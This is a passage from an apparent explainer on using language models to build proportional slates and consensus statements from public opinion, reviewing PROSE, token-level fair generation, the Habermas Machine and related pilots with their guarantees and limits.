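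Suppose people differ only in how cautious they want an AI to be, and like statements that are close to their own view. For two people with different views, a statement can appeal to both, to either one alone, or to neither. For three people, no statement can appeal to the most and least cautious but not to the one in between, so *d* is 2. If opinions vary along three dimensions in the same way, *d* is 4. In the contrived examples, *d* grows with the number of participants.

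Process 2 uses this structure to query samples instead of the whole pool. In each round, it draws a new random sample of the participants, drops those who already have a statement, and runs the generative query on the rest. The query's rank is slightly below a proportional share of the sample, and the process then matches slightly fewer than *n*/*k* people from the full pool to the new statement. This slack allows for statements that happen to be more popular in the sample than in the population. With four places, the rank is 23.4% of the sample instead of 25%, and each round matches 21.9% of the participants. At most an eighth of the participants are left at the end, too few to claim a place, and the process assigns them to the remaining slots.

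The slate satisfies BJR with probability at least 1 − δ if the sample size is of order:

*k*<sup>4</sup>(*d* + log(*k*/δ))

This number doesn't depend on *n*, so a sample large enough for a city is also large enough for a country. Fish and colleagues conclude that the process can scale to any number of participants with an ordinary model.

This is less practical than it sounds because the proof needs a large sample. It uses 16*Ck*<sup>4</sup>(*d* + log(*k*/δ)) people, where *C* is an unspecified constant. If *C* were 1, a slate of four with *d* = 4 and 95% confidence would need about 34,000 people. Nobody knows *d* for real opinions either. Fish and colleagues give a crude upper limit of about 20 per word, based on the number of possible texts. For 50-word statements, *d* could therefore be as high as 1,000, and the same calculation would give a sample of about four million. Much smaller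 samples may work well, as they did for the voting methods in the previous section, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

### From queries to prompts

The discriminative query uses a single prompt containing a participant's written answers and their ratings of some example statements, with explanations, followed by the new statement. The model gives a probability for each rating from 0 to 6, and the query returns the average rating weighted by those probabilities. These averages can be fractional, which makes ties less common when Process 1 chooses whom to match.

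The generative query was harder. When Fish and colleagues tried a single prompt, changing the rank hardly affected what the model wrote. The task requires finding *r* people who could agree on something and then writing a statement for them. GPT-4o struggled with the first part but did well on the second. So Fish and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each participant on 50 features drawn from summaries of the answers, and used a clustering algorithm to find like-minded people. GPT-4o then wrote a statement for each cluster, and they used discriminative queries to pick the best one.

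For a slate of five, the first round has nine clusters. The theorem assumes a search over all possible statements, but in practice the query picks the best of nine by predicted rating. Researchers can check a discriminative query's answer against the person's real rating, but they can't check a generative query this way because nobody knows what the best possible statement is.

Fish and colleagues therefore recommend that organizers "trust, but verify" when decisions are important. Participants would vote on the model's slate and on each other's statements. Organizers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements revealed a BJR violation. Otherwise, they could rerun the process or choose a slate that satisfies BJR for the statements people voted on. Even a badly corrupted model then couldn't produce a worse result than a vote on participants' own statements.

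This is a good safeguard, but it brings back the problem of missing votes, because a full check needs everybody's rating of every statement. It also can't detect a good statement that the model overlooked if no participant wrote it.

### Word budgets and imperfect answers

Boehmer and colleagues replaced the method's fixed number of statements with a limit on their total length, and worked out how much of the guarantee still holds when the model makes mistakes.

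The organizer sets a budget of *B* words, and each group controls a share in proportion to its size. With 100 people and 100 words, each person contributes one word, so a statement needs as many supporters as it has words. This helps C in the invented example, because its ten members can include the seven-word statement T without support from A or B. A's 60 members could have one long statement or several shorter ones.

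Small groups get short statements, though, which is a problem if their position is complicated. Ten people who want an assistant to follow religious teaching on some medical questions and doctors' advice on others would have to explain that in ten words.

The new generative query takes a group *G*, a rating ℓ and a maximum length *c*. It returns the statement of at most *c* words that the most people in *G* rate at ℓ or higher. The original query fixed the number of people and maximized their rating, while this one fixes the rating and maximizes the number of people. The algorithm works as follows:

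1. Put everyone in the pool and set ℓ to the top rating.
2. For each allowed length in turn, generate one or more statements and use discriminative queries to count how many people in the pool rate each at ℓ or higher.
3. If the most popular one has enough supporters to pay for its words, add it to the slate. Match it to as many supporters as it needs, starting with those who have the highest predicted ratings, and take them out of the pool.
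4. When no length yields an affordable statement, lower ℓ by one and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the pool is empty.

With perfect answers, this satisfies a version of BJR in which a group's claim depends on the length of the statement it wants. It also partly fixes BJR's limitation of counting only one statement per person, since a supporter of both P and U ("say how sure it is") could get a longer statement that covers both. Boehmer and colleagues prove that their condition implies a version of extended justified representation (EJR) if each person's rating of two statements combined equals the sum of their separate ratings. That can't always hold on a fixed scale, because someone who gives each of two statements a 6 can't give the combination a 12.

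Four numbers describe the model's mistakes:

- β is the largest error in any predicted rating.
- γ is the share of the best statement's supporters that the generated statement is sure to have. At 0.8, it has at least 80% as many.
- δ is how far below ℓ a person's rating can be while the generative query still counts them as a supporter.
- μ allows for a model that writes less than the limit. At 0.9, the generated statement only has to compete with statements up to 90% of the maximum length. Boehmer and colleagues added this because GPT-4o often wrote too little.

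With these errors, a more thorough version of the algorithm tries every length and generates statements for every rating above ℓ. It guarantees that no group has a valid objection unless the group is at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size and, for some rating θ, all its members rate the missing statement at θ or higher and their matched statement below θ − (2β + δ). The prediction error β counts twice because the model can underestimate how much the group likes a statement and overestimate how much a person likes their matched statement.

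The guarantee weakens quickly. If β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9, a group has to be 1.39 times as large for an objection to count, and the gap has to be more than three points. In the invented example, suppose every statement on a slate of four has the same length. The slate of U, S ("always say it is not a doctor") and a paraphrase of each violates exact BJR but would pass under the weaker condition. An objection would take 35 people, but only those matched to a statement they rate at 1 could object, and under a suitable matching there are at most 15 of them.

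The error β is also the largest error for any person and statement, not the average. On a scale from 0 to 6, a single prediction that is off by three points raises the gap a group needs in order to object to more than six points. No group could then object, so the guarantee would rule nothing out.

No other algorithm could do much better with the same queries. Boehmer and colleagues prove that the 2β + δ term is the best possible, and that no algorithm can guarantee a group-size factor below |*W*| / (μ(γ|*W*| + 1)), where |*W*| is the number of statements on the slate. With the errors above, this bound is 1.11 for five statements and 1.31 for 20, compared with the algorithm's 1.39, and the gap keeps shrinking as slates get longer. If all statements cost the same and the organizer knows γ and μ, a modified algorithm eliminates the gap.

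The team simulated 60 people with random opinions on five issues and added random errors to the queries. On average, violations were much smaller than the theorem's guarantee allows. A faster version, which has no guarantee when predicted ratings are wrong, did almost as well as the thorough one. The thorough version had a larger advantage when the errors were as harmful as possible instead of random. Real errors could fall between these two cases, since a model that is wrong about one minority will make the same mistake about all of its members.

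Boehmer and colleagues used GPT-4o to implement the algorithm as PROSE, the Proportional Slate Engine. They designed it to need only a target length and some text from each person, whereas the original process relied on a detailed survey. Extra candidates can't weaken the guarantee, so PROSE generates statements in several ways and keeps the one with the most predicted supporters. This takes a lot of computation. Slates for 41 to 80 people took 31 to 65 minutes and used 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens.

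### Whether the model controls the agenda

Blair and Larson (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*. Open-ended methods are supposed to take control of the agenda away from whoever writes the options on a ballot, but a language model that writes the options gains some of that control. A prompt may tell it to find a statement that everyone can accept, but nobody can see how it interprets this instruction, which tradeoffs it makes or which parts of people's opinions it emphasizes. Fish and colleagues' theorem assumes that the model finds the best statement. Voting afterward, as in Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, can only choose among the statements that the model wrote.

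The objection is strong. If a model never wrote anything about religion, Process 1 could leave C's main concern off a slate of ten with no visible fault. The check against participants' own statements would catch this failure, because one participant wrote T. It would be less useful for finding missing compromises, which participants rarely write themselves.

Blair and Larson instead apply a fairness rule while the text is being written. They treat writing as a series of choices, each adding a token. Each participant has a stand-in, a language model with that person's opinion in its prompt. Given the text so far, *s*, the stand-in for person *i* assigns a probability π<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) to each possible next token *a*. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a statement gives the statement's value to person *i*.

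They illustrate this with one person who wants to "go solar" and another who wants to "go nuclear". For simplicity, each choice adds a whole phrase. (The numbers are only illustrative, as some of the probabilities for competing phrases add up to more than 1.)

| "We should…" | Value to solar supporter | Value to nuclear supporter | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy, with a diverse portfolio | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.56 |
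| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| invest in clean energy, prioritizing solar | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

One of their two aims is to find the statement that is best for the worst-off person. Here that is the diverse portfolio, because its lower value is higher than the lower value of any other statement.

Their other aim is a fair lottery over statements. A lottery *p* is in the ex-ante core if no group *G* can find another lottery *p*′ for which

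(|*G*|/*n*) × *U*<sub>i</sub>(*p*′) ≥ *U*<sub>i</sub>(*p*) for everyone in *G*,

with a strict improvement for at least one member. *U*<sub>i</sub> is the average value of the lottery to person *i*. In other words, a tenth of the participants can't do better by taking a tenth of the probability and spending it on statements of their choice.

The lottery that maximizes Nash welfare, the product of everyone's average values, is always in the core. If A, B and C each valued only their own statement, this lottery would choose P with 60% probability, R with 30% and T with 10%. Blair and Larson then turn the lottery into a rule for writing a statement one token at a time. The probability of each possible next token is the total probability of the statements that continue with it, divided by the total for all statements that begin with the text so far.

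A lottery is fair before the draw, but its result may not be. If a developer used the drawn statement as a rule for its assistant, there would be a 10% chance that the rule was T, which 90 people reject. Blair and Larson acknowledge that many applications need a single statement, and they have no guarantee for that case.

### What the word-by-word guarantee assumes

Calculating the lottery requires a list of all possible statements. With ten options for each token, there are 10<sup>20</sup> statements of 20 tokens. Blair and Larson tested the core property on an artificial tree with only 81 possible sequences. No group could improve on their lottery in this test, but groups could improve on both a uniform lottery and the sequence with the highest total value. For longer texts, they suggest choosing blocks of several tokens at a time to reduce the number of statements. The core guarantee then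 applies only to the statements that remain. They prove that the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large, since the method may discard the statements that everyone values.

To write a single statement, a language model can use approximate search. Beam search keeps the few best partial statements at each step and extends them. Lookahead search evaluates several tokens ahead before choosing the next one. When people disagree, a search that considers only the next token may choose empty phrases. Searching further ahead can find a phrase that starts out controversial and then adds a suitable qualification.

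They tested both searches on three issues from the Habermas Machine's data, using Llama 3.1 8B both to write the statements and to stand in for the participants. They scored each statement by its perplexity for the worst-off participant, which is lower when the text is more predictable to that participant's stand-in.

| Method | Average perplexity for the worst-off participant |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
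| Lookahead search | 4.18 |
| Best of four ordinary drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine's procedure, using prompts | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

This shows that the searches work as optimizers. It is weak evidence that people would prefer the resulting statements, because beam search optimizes the same score that the test uses. The comparison with the original Habermas Machine is especially unfair, as Blair and Larson partly acknowledge. A different model wrote that system's statements, so they would probably have been less predictable to Llama whatever their content.

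The method also assumes that a person values a statement more if their stand-in is more likely to write it. Blair and Larson checked this with 42 people's written opinions on abortion and their ratings of five statements. The correlation between likelihood and rating rose as the stand-in was given more of a person's opinion, but they still call it "somewhat low" with the full text. In other tests, a stand-in's prompt mainly affected the words it was relevant to. For example, telling the model that it was morning had its largest effect on the choice between spaghetti and pancakes.

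Multiplying probabilities also favors short statements. If every token has a probability of one half, a ten-token statement has a value of about one in a thousand and a 20-token statement about one in a million. A person who prefers the longer, more careful version therefore appears to prefer the shorter one. The perplexity measure avoids this by averaging over tokens, but the core guarantee uses the plain product.

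The method also doesn't remove the model's control over the agenda. A base model suggests likely next tokens, only two at a time in the lookahead experiment, and the search chooses among them, so a phrase the model never suggests can't appear. People can now inspect how the search chooses, which is an improvement, but the suggestions are as opaque as before. Blair and Larson recommend using the results as material for discussion, not as binding decisions.

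### Replacing the generative query

Another response is to require less of the model. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* draws statements at random from a fixed source, such as a model with a fixed prompt, instead of searching for the best one. It looks for one common-ground statement rather than a slate. After many draws, randomly chosen participants take turns striking out the remaining statement they like least, and the last statement left wins.

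With high probability, no group can block the winner. A group with a share *v* of the participants can block a statement only if every member prefers more than 1 − *v* + ε of the source's output to it, where ε is the margin of error. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of participants, and the paper proves that no algorithm can succeed with fundamentally fewer. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 10,800 statements. Only 30 draws would be enough to include a suitable statement, but the rest are needed to identify it. Nobody could read 10,800 statements to choose the worst, so a model would have to predict people's choices, and its errors could again affect the result.

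The source also determines how much protection a minority gets. If the source writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time, the minority can easily block the insults because its members prefer nearly everything else. If most of the output were insulting, the minority couldn't block all of it. The paper acknowledges that participants would have to find the source broadly acceptable. One of its suggestions is to pick a random participant's characteristics for each draw and have the model write from that person's perspective.

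Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, drop the generative query because it takes too many model calls for an assistant that has to answer quickly. They simulate perhaps 1,000 people and select about ten of the simulated answers to represent the population. In the basic version, each person has a budget of 1, and the algorithm gradually lowers the rating a person must give an answer to count as its supporter. When an answer's supporters have *n*/*k* left between them, the algorithm adds the answer to the slate and deducts that amount from their budgets. In the invented example, this would also select P twice and R once, leaving a total budget of 25 for the last place.

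The resulting slate satisfies a condition in the same family as justified representation. If a group of at least ℓ × *n*/*k* people all rate an answer that isn't on the slate at *t* or higher, at least ℓ answers on the slate must each get a rating of *t* or higher from someone in the group. The basic version requires an answer from every simulation, so a second version predicts which ten to run. It relies on a model in which a few numbers describe each person's preferences and each answer, like the latent factor models that predict missing votes. Its guarantee gets weaker as the simulations represent people less faithfully.

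This takes far fewer resources than Process 1, but it leaves no chance to write a new statement that brings different people together, because every answer comes from one simulated person. The team tested it on political questions from Remesh and personal dilemmas from Reddit. It met the condition more often than random selection or ordinary clustering, but the test measured how well the slates represented the simulations, not the people behind them.

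## How well model-written statements represent people

The guarantees in the previous section hold for a model that predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. Fish and colleagues tested how close GPT-4o comes by comparing its predictions with people's real ratings. They also ran two pilots in which members of the public rated the finished slates.

### Predicting ratings

The prediction test used a survey about abortion. Each of 100 US residents answered several open questions at length, then rated how well five example statements captured their viewpoint, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained each rating. Most of the scale is positive so that people could distinguish between statements they broadly agreed with.

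For each person, the team hid one rating and asked GPT-4o to predict it from everything else. Doing this for all five statements produced 500 predictions, which differed from the real ratings by 0.93 points on average.

Process 1 uses only the order of the ratings, so predicting which of two ratings is higher matters more than predicting their exact values. When the real ratings differed, GPT-4o ordered 86.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. It rarely made a mistake when the real ratings were more than one point apart.

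A model could do fairly well on this test using only each statement's overall popularity. The team therefore also tested it on pairs of different people's ratings of the same statement, and accuracy was still 83.3%. Process 1 makes the same comparison when matching people to a statement, so it would put about one pair in six in the wrong order.

Abortion is probably an easy topic for this test because people's views on it tend to follow familiar patterns. Two of the five example statements were also so similar that people's ratings of them had a correlation of 0.88. When the team hid someone's rating of one, the prompt still contained their rating of the other. Predictions could be worse for a newer question, such as what an AI should remember about its users.

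An average error of 0.93 also makes the guarantee for imperfect queries very weak, because the guarantee depends on the largest error. The largest error is at least as big as the average, so on this data the guarantee would not cover any objection based on a gap of less than 1.86 points (twice the average), and the real threshold is probably much higher.

### Judging the writing

Testing how well a model writes statements is harder. The participants had finished the survey before the model wrote any, so they never rated its statements. Fish and colleagues had to compare different ways of writing statements by the predicted ratings of the statements each one produced.

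In an experiment with the older GPT-4, they repeatedly drew 40 of 100 participants and looked for a statement that at least 20 of them would rate highly. This imitates the fourth round of Process 1 with five places on the slate. They tried four prompts, which contained the opinions of:

- all 40 people
- five people chosen at random
- six people with similar opinions
- one person chosen at random

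The prompt that covered six like-minded people did best overall and never produced a very unpopular statement. Prompts that covered large groups tended to produce bland text, apparently because the model kept to what everyone could accept. Both results support the team's later decision to use a clustering algorithm to group people.

Even so, one of the other three prompts wrote the best statement in about two-thirds of the 50 runs. That is a reason to generate several drafts and keep the one with the best predicted ratings. Doing this was expensive in 2023, when the predictions for this experiment alone cost about $500.

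The draft that the model scores highest is more likely to be one that it overrates. Errors about individual people would partly cancel out, but the model may misjudge a statement in the same way for many people. Only ratings from real people can show how much this matters.

### A pilot on chatbot personalization

In the first pilot, run in November 2023 as part of OpenAI's grant program, the team asked 100 US residents how far a chatbot such as ChatGPT should adapt to a user's preferences. The team recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and balanced the sample by age, gender and race.

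Participants read background information and decided whether a chatbot should personalize its answer in each of three scenarios. They then wrote about the tradeoffs, the rules they wanted, and the arguments for and against those rules. They also rated six example statements that GPT-4 had written without seeing their answers.

GPT-4 and Process 1 turned all this into a slate of five statements. Each statement consisted of a rule, a short reason for it and an example, so that the slate would be useful to developers. The main concerns in the statements were privacy and data security, users' control over personalization, and truthfulness.

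A new sample of 100 US residents then rated the statements, and the team assigned 20 people to each one so that the overall ratings were as high as possible. Of the 100, 75 said their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". Each group also clearly preferred its own statement to the other four, so the statements weren't just five versions of one popular view.

These ratings make a violation of balanced justified representation (BJR) unlikely. A violation would take 20 people with a shared objection, and only seven rated their statement below "mostly". It could therefore occur only if the same missing statement perfectly captured the opinions of 20 of the 25 people without a "perfect" match.

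Four of the seven didn't trust chatbot companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe, and a privacy rule is of little use to someone who expects the company to ignore it. Three thought the benefits of using all the available data outweighed the privacy risks.

The 93% figure is hard to interpret by itself, because people may give high ratings to any sensible rule about privacy, including one a model wrote without reading anybody's opinions. The second pilot included a comparison that helps with this.

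### A pilot on abortion

In August 2024, the team ran the process with GPT-4o on the abortion survey described above. This time they balanced the sample by gender and by vote in the 2020 presidential election. They also removed answers that participants seemed to have generated with AI, such as one that included a notice that the participant had reached GPT-4o's free usage limit.

Three of the five statements on the slate supported legal abortion as a private healthcare decision. One supported a ban on abortion in most cases. The last opposed abortion as a form of birth control, accepted it when the mother's life is in danger or after rape or incest, and called for better education.

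This division roughly matches the views of the 100 people whose answers went into it. About 60 of them preferred one of the two pro-choice example statements, 17 preferred restricting abortion to certain circumstances, and 15 preferred making it illegal. The remaining eight or so preferred a cutoff after the first trimester, but they were too few to get one of the five places.

Another 100 US residents rated this slate and a second one, which GPT-4o had written from a single prompt. The team again matched 20 people to each statement on each slate.

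| | Process 1 | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People who chose "exceptionally" (6) | 54 | 50 |
| People who chose "excellently" (5) | 30 | 28 |
| People who chose a rating below "well" (3) | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared objection | 5 | 9 |
| Most people who preferred the same missing statement | 6 | 12 |

Both slates scored far above 2.74, the average rating across all ten statements. But Process 1 scored only 0.16 points higher than the single prompt and had six more people in the top two categories. With 100 participants, a difference that small could be due to chance.

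### What the algorithm adds

The last two rows of the table are more informative about representation. Fish and colleagues looked for possible objections to each slate among the five statements on the other, and counted the largest group that shared the kind of objection BJR considers. A violation would take 20 people, and the largest group was much smaller than that for both slates.

The nine objectors to the single prompt's slate wanted one of the pro-choice statements from the Process 1 slate. The five objectors to the Process 1 slate wanted a statement calling for abortion to be illegal in all cases.

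Only two of the five statements from the single prompt supported broad legal access to abortion, although about 60% of participants did. The other three supported a cutoff during pregnancy, a ban with exceptions, and a total ban. GPT-4o had identified the main positions but not how common they were, so the algorithm helped here mainly by getting the proportions right.

The drawback is that the three pro-choice statements from Process 1 are so similar that participants in every group rated them about the same. The single prompt's slate covers a wider range of positions in the same number of statements.

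A single prompt probably also does better on abortion than it would on most questions about AI. GPT-4o's training data contains decades of argument and polling about abortion, so the model could predict the main positions. It would have less data on questions the public has only recently started to discuss.

The objection test was also limited because it checked each slate against only five alternatives. The ratings rule out some violations the test could have missed. Only 16 people rated their statement from Process 1 below 5, so 20 people could object only if they all rated some missing statement at 6. For the single prompt's slate, 22 people gave ratings below 5, so more violations are possible.

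### Matching people after they rate

In both pilots, the team matched people to statements after seeing their ratings, which raises the scores. Suppose people rated five statements at random, with a 30% chance of giving each one a top-two rating. About 83% would give at least one statement that rating, and the team could match most of those people to a statement they had rated that highly.

Real ratings aren't random, so this exaggerates the effect. Looking for each person's best match is also reasonable, since a slate is supposed to offer everyone something. The people in the fresh samples took no part in Process 1, so it hadn't matched them to any statements. Both slates in the abortion pilot were scored the same way, so the comparison between them is fair.

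But the ratings, including the 84% in the top two categories, would be lower if Process 1 had to predict which statement fits each person, because it would make mistakes. Results from PROSE, the later system that divides a word budget among groups, give some idea of how much lower. Boehmer and colleagues scored PROSE using its own matching and report that rematching people afterward would typically have raised the average by about 15%.

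### Drug reviews and a Kentucky town

Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on texts that people had already written for other purposes. Three of the four datasets each contained reviews by 80 patients. Two of these datasets were about a birth control pill and one was about a weight-loss drug. The team selected the reviews so that good and bad ratings were both well represented, then hid the ratings from PROSE. The fourth dataset contained comments that 41 people made in the Polis conversation in Bowling Green.

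The budget was 160 words for each set of reviews and 164 for Bowling Green, or two words per patient and four per resident. PROSE competed with four simpler methods:

- **Five statements:** a version of PROSE that writes five statements of any length
- **Clustering:** a method that groups similar texts and writes one statement per group
- **One prompt with texts:** a single prompt that contains everyone's text
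- **One prompt, topic only:** a single prompt that names the topic and contains none of the texts

The table shows the average score, from 1 to 6, for how well people's matched statements represented them.

| Method | Birth control, all ratings | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Weight loss | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | **3.42** | **3.87** | **3.39** | **3.54** |
| Five statements | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
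| Clustering | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt with texts | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One prompt, topic only | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

PROSE came first on every dataset, even against the five-statement version, whose slates were two to three times as long. Its actual lead over the single prompts is somewhat larger than reported, because the team matched people to the single-prompt slates after scoring them.

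The weight-loss reviews are an exception to this pattern. PROSE's leads over the five-statement version and over the prompt without reviews weren't statistically significant at the 5% level. GPT-4o also did better on this dataset when given no reviews than when given all of them. As with abortion, the model may already have been able to predict roughly what people say about the topic.

The team then took 100 statements that PROSE had generated during each run and checked how many revealed a BJR violation. Between 5% and 19% of them revealed one in PROSE's slates, compared with 13% to 68% for the other methods. So PROSE violated the exact condition on all four datasets, though less often than the alternatives. The test probably favors PROSE, because it had already evaluated these statements and selected others instead.

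GPT-4o scored these slates, and no patient or resident rated any of them. The team prompted the model to work through what a statement left out or contradicted before giving a number. They used a different prompt from PROSE's own so that PROSE wouldn't be optimizing the score used to evaluate it, but GPT-4o had also written and selected the statements.

Boehmer and colleagues checked the grading prompt against real votes by 51 Bowling Green participants. For 84% of them, the prompt gave a higher average score to five statements they had agreed with than to five they had disagreed with. PROSE's own prediction prompt also reached 84%. This is a fairly easy test, since averaging over five statements hides many individual mistakes, and it doesn't show whether the difference between a 3.1 and a 3.4 matters to people.

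The two prompts' results had a correlation of only 0.13 across the 51 people. The team presents this as evidence that the grading is independent of PROSE. But two good measures of the same opinions should agree, so the low correlation could also mean that at least one is noisy.

PROSE's slates are also hard to read. For the first birth control dataset, it produced 14 statements, including two nearly identical ones about side effects that fade and one that consists only of the word "Disappointing." The slates are fragmented, even though people's predicted ratings for their own statements are high, because PROSE starts by requiring very high ratings. A detailed statement may narrowly miss the required support, so PROSE adds a short one that suits a few of the same people. When PROSE then lowers the required rating, those people can no longer count toward the detailed statement, and the cycle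 repeats.

### One statement for a small group

Other systems look for a single statement that everyone in a group can accept. Bakker and colleagues (2022) built an early one in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, which Fish and colleagues credit as an inspiration. Up to five people write their opinions on a moral or political question. A language model drafts 16 statements, and a second model, trained on people's ratings of earlier drafts, predicts how much each member would agree with each. The system combines these predictions into a group score, such as the average, and shows the highest-scoring draft.

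People preferred its statements to those of an ordinary prompted model more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinion written by a person more than 65% of the time. In another test, members whose opinions the team secretly left out were more likely to disagree with the result. This is good evidence that the statements depended on what people wrote and weren't just pleasant text about the topic.

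Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine extended this approach with real votes and a chance to object. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas's work on communication inspired the system. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 UK participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

Members of a small group first write their opinions in private. The system then drafts four sets of 16 statements and shortlists one from each set by simulating an election with predicted rankings. The members rank the four shortlisted statements and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft new candidates in the same way, and the members vote again.

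### Results against human mediators

Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those written by human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The margin was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a preference of just over 56% for the AI statements, where 50% would be a tie. The human mediators were ordinary participants, and trained facilitators might have done better.

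*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by the system's developers, argues that its main advantage is speed and scale, more than outperforming humans. The essay also reports that people approved of the revised statements more than the original ones, even after the team accounted for the extra time and effort people had put in. The critiques therefore seem to have improved the text.

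Groups were less divided after using the system. Just showing people one another's opinions didn't have this effect, according to Tessler and colleagues, so something about the mediation probably caused it. This makes high approval harder to interpret. People may approve of a statement because it describes what they already thought or because reading it changed their minds, and their approval is evidence of representation only in the first case.

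The team also measured how much weight minority opinions received. They divided each group into a majority and a minority by their initial answers to the question. They then converted the opinions and the winning statement into lists of numbers that capture their meaning, and estimated which mixture of the opinions came closest to the statement. The minority's weight was roughly proportional to its size in the first round, and more than proportional after the critiques.

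That is encouraging for a system meant to find common ground, but similarity between texts is an imperfect measure. For example, "we support the tax, although some of us worry about small businesses" mentions the minority's concern but takes the majority's side. A similarity measure could count this statement as including the minority even if people in the minority would vote against it.

### Objections to the Habermas Machine

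*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* objects to how the Habermas Machine counts votes. The system uses the Schulze rule, which compares statements in pairs and always picks a statement that would beat each of the others in a majority vote. In the invented example, 60 people rate P ("answer directly and cite sources") above everything else, so P would win even though 37 people reject it. In a group of five, if three people share a favorite, it wins whatever the other two prefer.

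The finding about minority influence is an average over many groups, so it doesn't remove this problem. Most groups may produce statements that take the minority into account while a few produce statements that override it. A voting rule with proportional vetoes, like the one described in the previous section, would protect the minority in every group.

The Schulze rule also gives the same result when copies of a statement are added. This is usually an advantage, because nobody can win by submitting the same idea many times. But it also means that a statement's rarity doesn't count against it. In the earlier example of a model that insults a minority 1% of the time, the insult wins if a slim majority prefers it to the 99 interchangeable neutral statements.

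Other critics question the system's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Volpe's argument that the system is based on a misreading of Habermas, who didn't think deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus. On this view, people should govern themselves by giving and answering reasons, and a system that searches for the most acceptable text may get in the way. The same paper cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the training data, the optimization target and the voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical results but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

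These objections are strongest when a group needs to work together afterward. Neighbors may trust each other more after arguing over a plan than after ranking four statements about it. The objections matter less for a developer that wants to know which rule thousands of strangers could accept, since those strangers would never have met. The developer would still have to justify looking for one statement when people hold incompatible views.

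*Habermolt* (2026) points out that systems like the Habermas Machine reduce the mediator's work but still require participants to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but it would also remove the stage at which people read a draft and object to it, unless they check what their representatives have agreed to. Evidence on any of these designs is still thin, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models do such tasks.

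### A test with a newer model

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* also includes experiments with a more recent model, GPT-5 mini, but the voters were simulated. The researchers gave the model descriptions of 100 fictional Americans and had it write a statement for each of them on a political topic, then rank all 100 statements from each person's perspective. They did this for six topics, including abortion, healthcare and policing.

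Each method had to find common ground for everyone using only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. Some methods selected one of the 20 statements, while others had GPT-5 mini write a new one. The paper measures a result by its "critical ε", the smallest margin of error at which no group can block it, so zero is the best score. A much worse score of 0.28 would result, for example, if 64% of voters all preferred the same 64% of statements to the chosen one.

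With a mixed population, the model's statements did fairly well but weren't clearly better than a vote. When GPT-5 mini was given the voters' rankings or descriptions, it did better than the Schulze rule on abortion but worse on four of the six topics. A rule based on proportional vetoes did better than both, with scores close to zero. On five of the six topics, the model did worse when given the 20 statements without the rankings than when given only the topic.

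The researchers then repeated the test with only conservative voters, whom they identified by keywords in their descriptions. The table shows the average scores for abortion, the topic on which the model performed worst.

| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional vetoes | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model sees only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model sees 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
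| Model sees 20 statements and the rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Model sees descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

With conservative voters, three of the four versions of the model wrote statements that did worse than one picked at random, including the version that could see how 20 of the voters had ranked 20 statements. The researchers had expected the model to struggle with a population that leans strongly one way, because developers train models to suit the general public. Descriptions of the voters helped the model most. Given these descriptions, it scored below 0.01 on the other five topics.

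GPT-5 mini also simulated the voters, so these results don't show how real conservatives would react. Still, the model wrote a poor compromise for people whose preferences it had simulated itself. An organizer who tested the model only on a mixed sample would have missed this problem.

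## Drafting rules for AI assistants from points of agreement

A slate or a group statement summarizes opinions, so a developer still has to turn it into rules. Konya and colleagues designed their 2023 process to produce rules directly. Experts edit the draft rules, and the public votes on the result. They tested the process with US participants on how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information.

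### Five stages in two weeks

Each run had five stages and took about two weeks:

1. Between 250 and 300 people took part in a Remesh dialogue, where they learned about the issue, discussed it and suggested rules.
2. GPT-4 turned the answers with the broadest support into draft clauses, and the facilitators chose some of them as the initial policy.
3. Experts commented on the draft, and the facilitators revised it.
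4. Another 250 to 300 people read the new version, raised concerns and gave arguments for and against it. The facilitators revised it again.
5. A final group of 1,000 people voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

The 1,000 voters also saw a "citizens' statement", which the facilitators compiled from the most widely accepted arguments on both sides in stage 4. Opinion polls rarely give people the case against a proposal, so these voters were better informed than most survey respondents.

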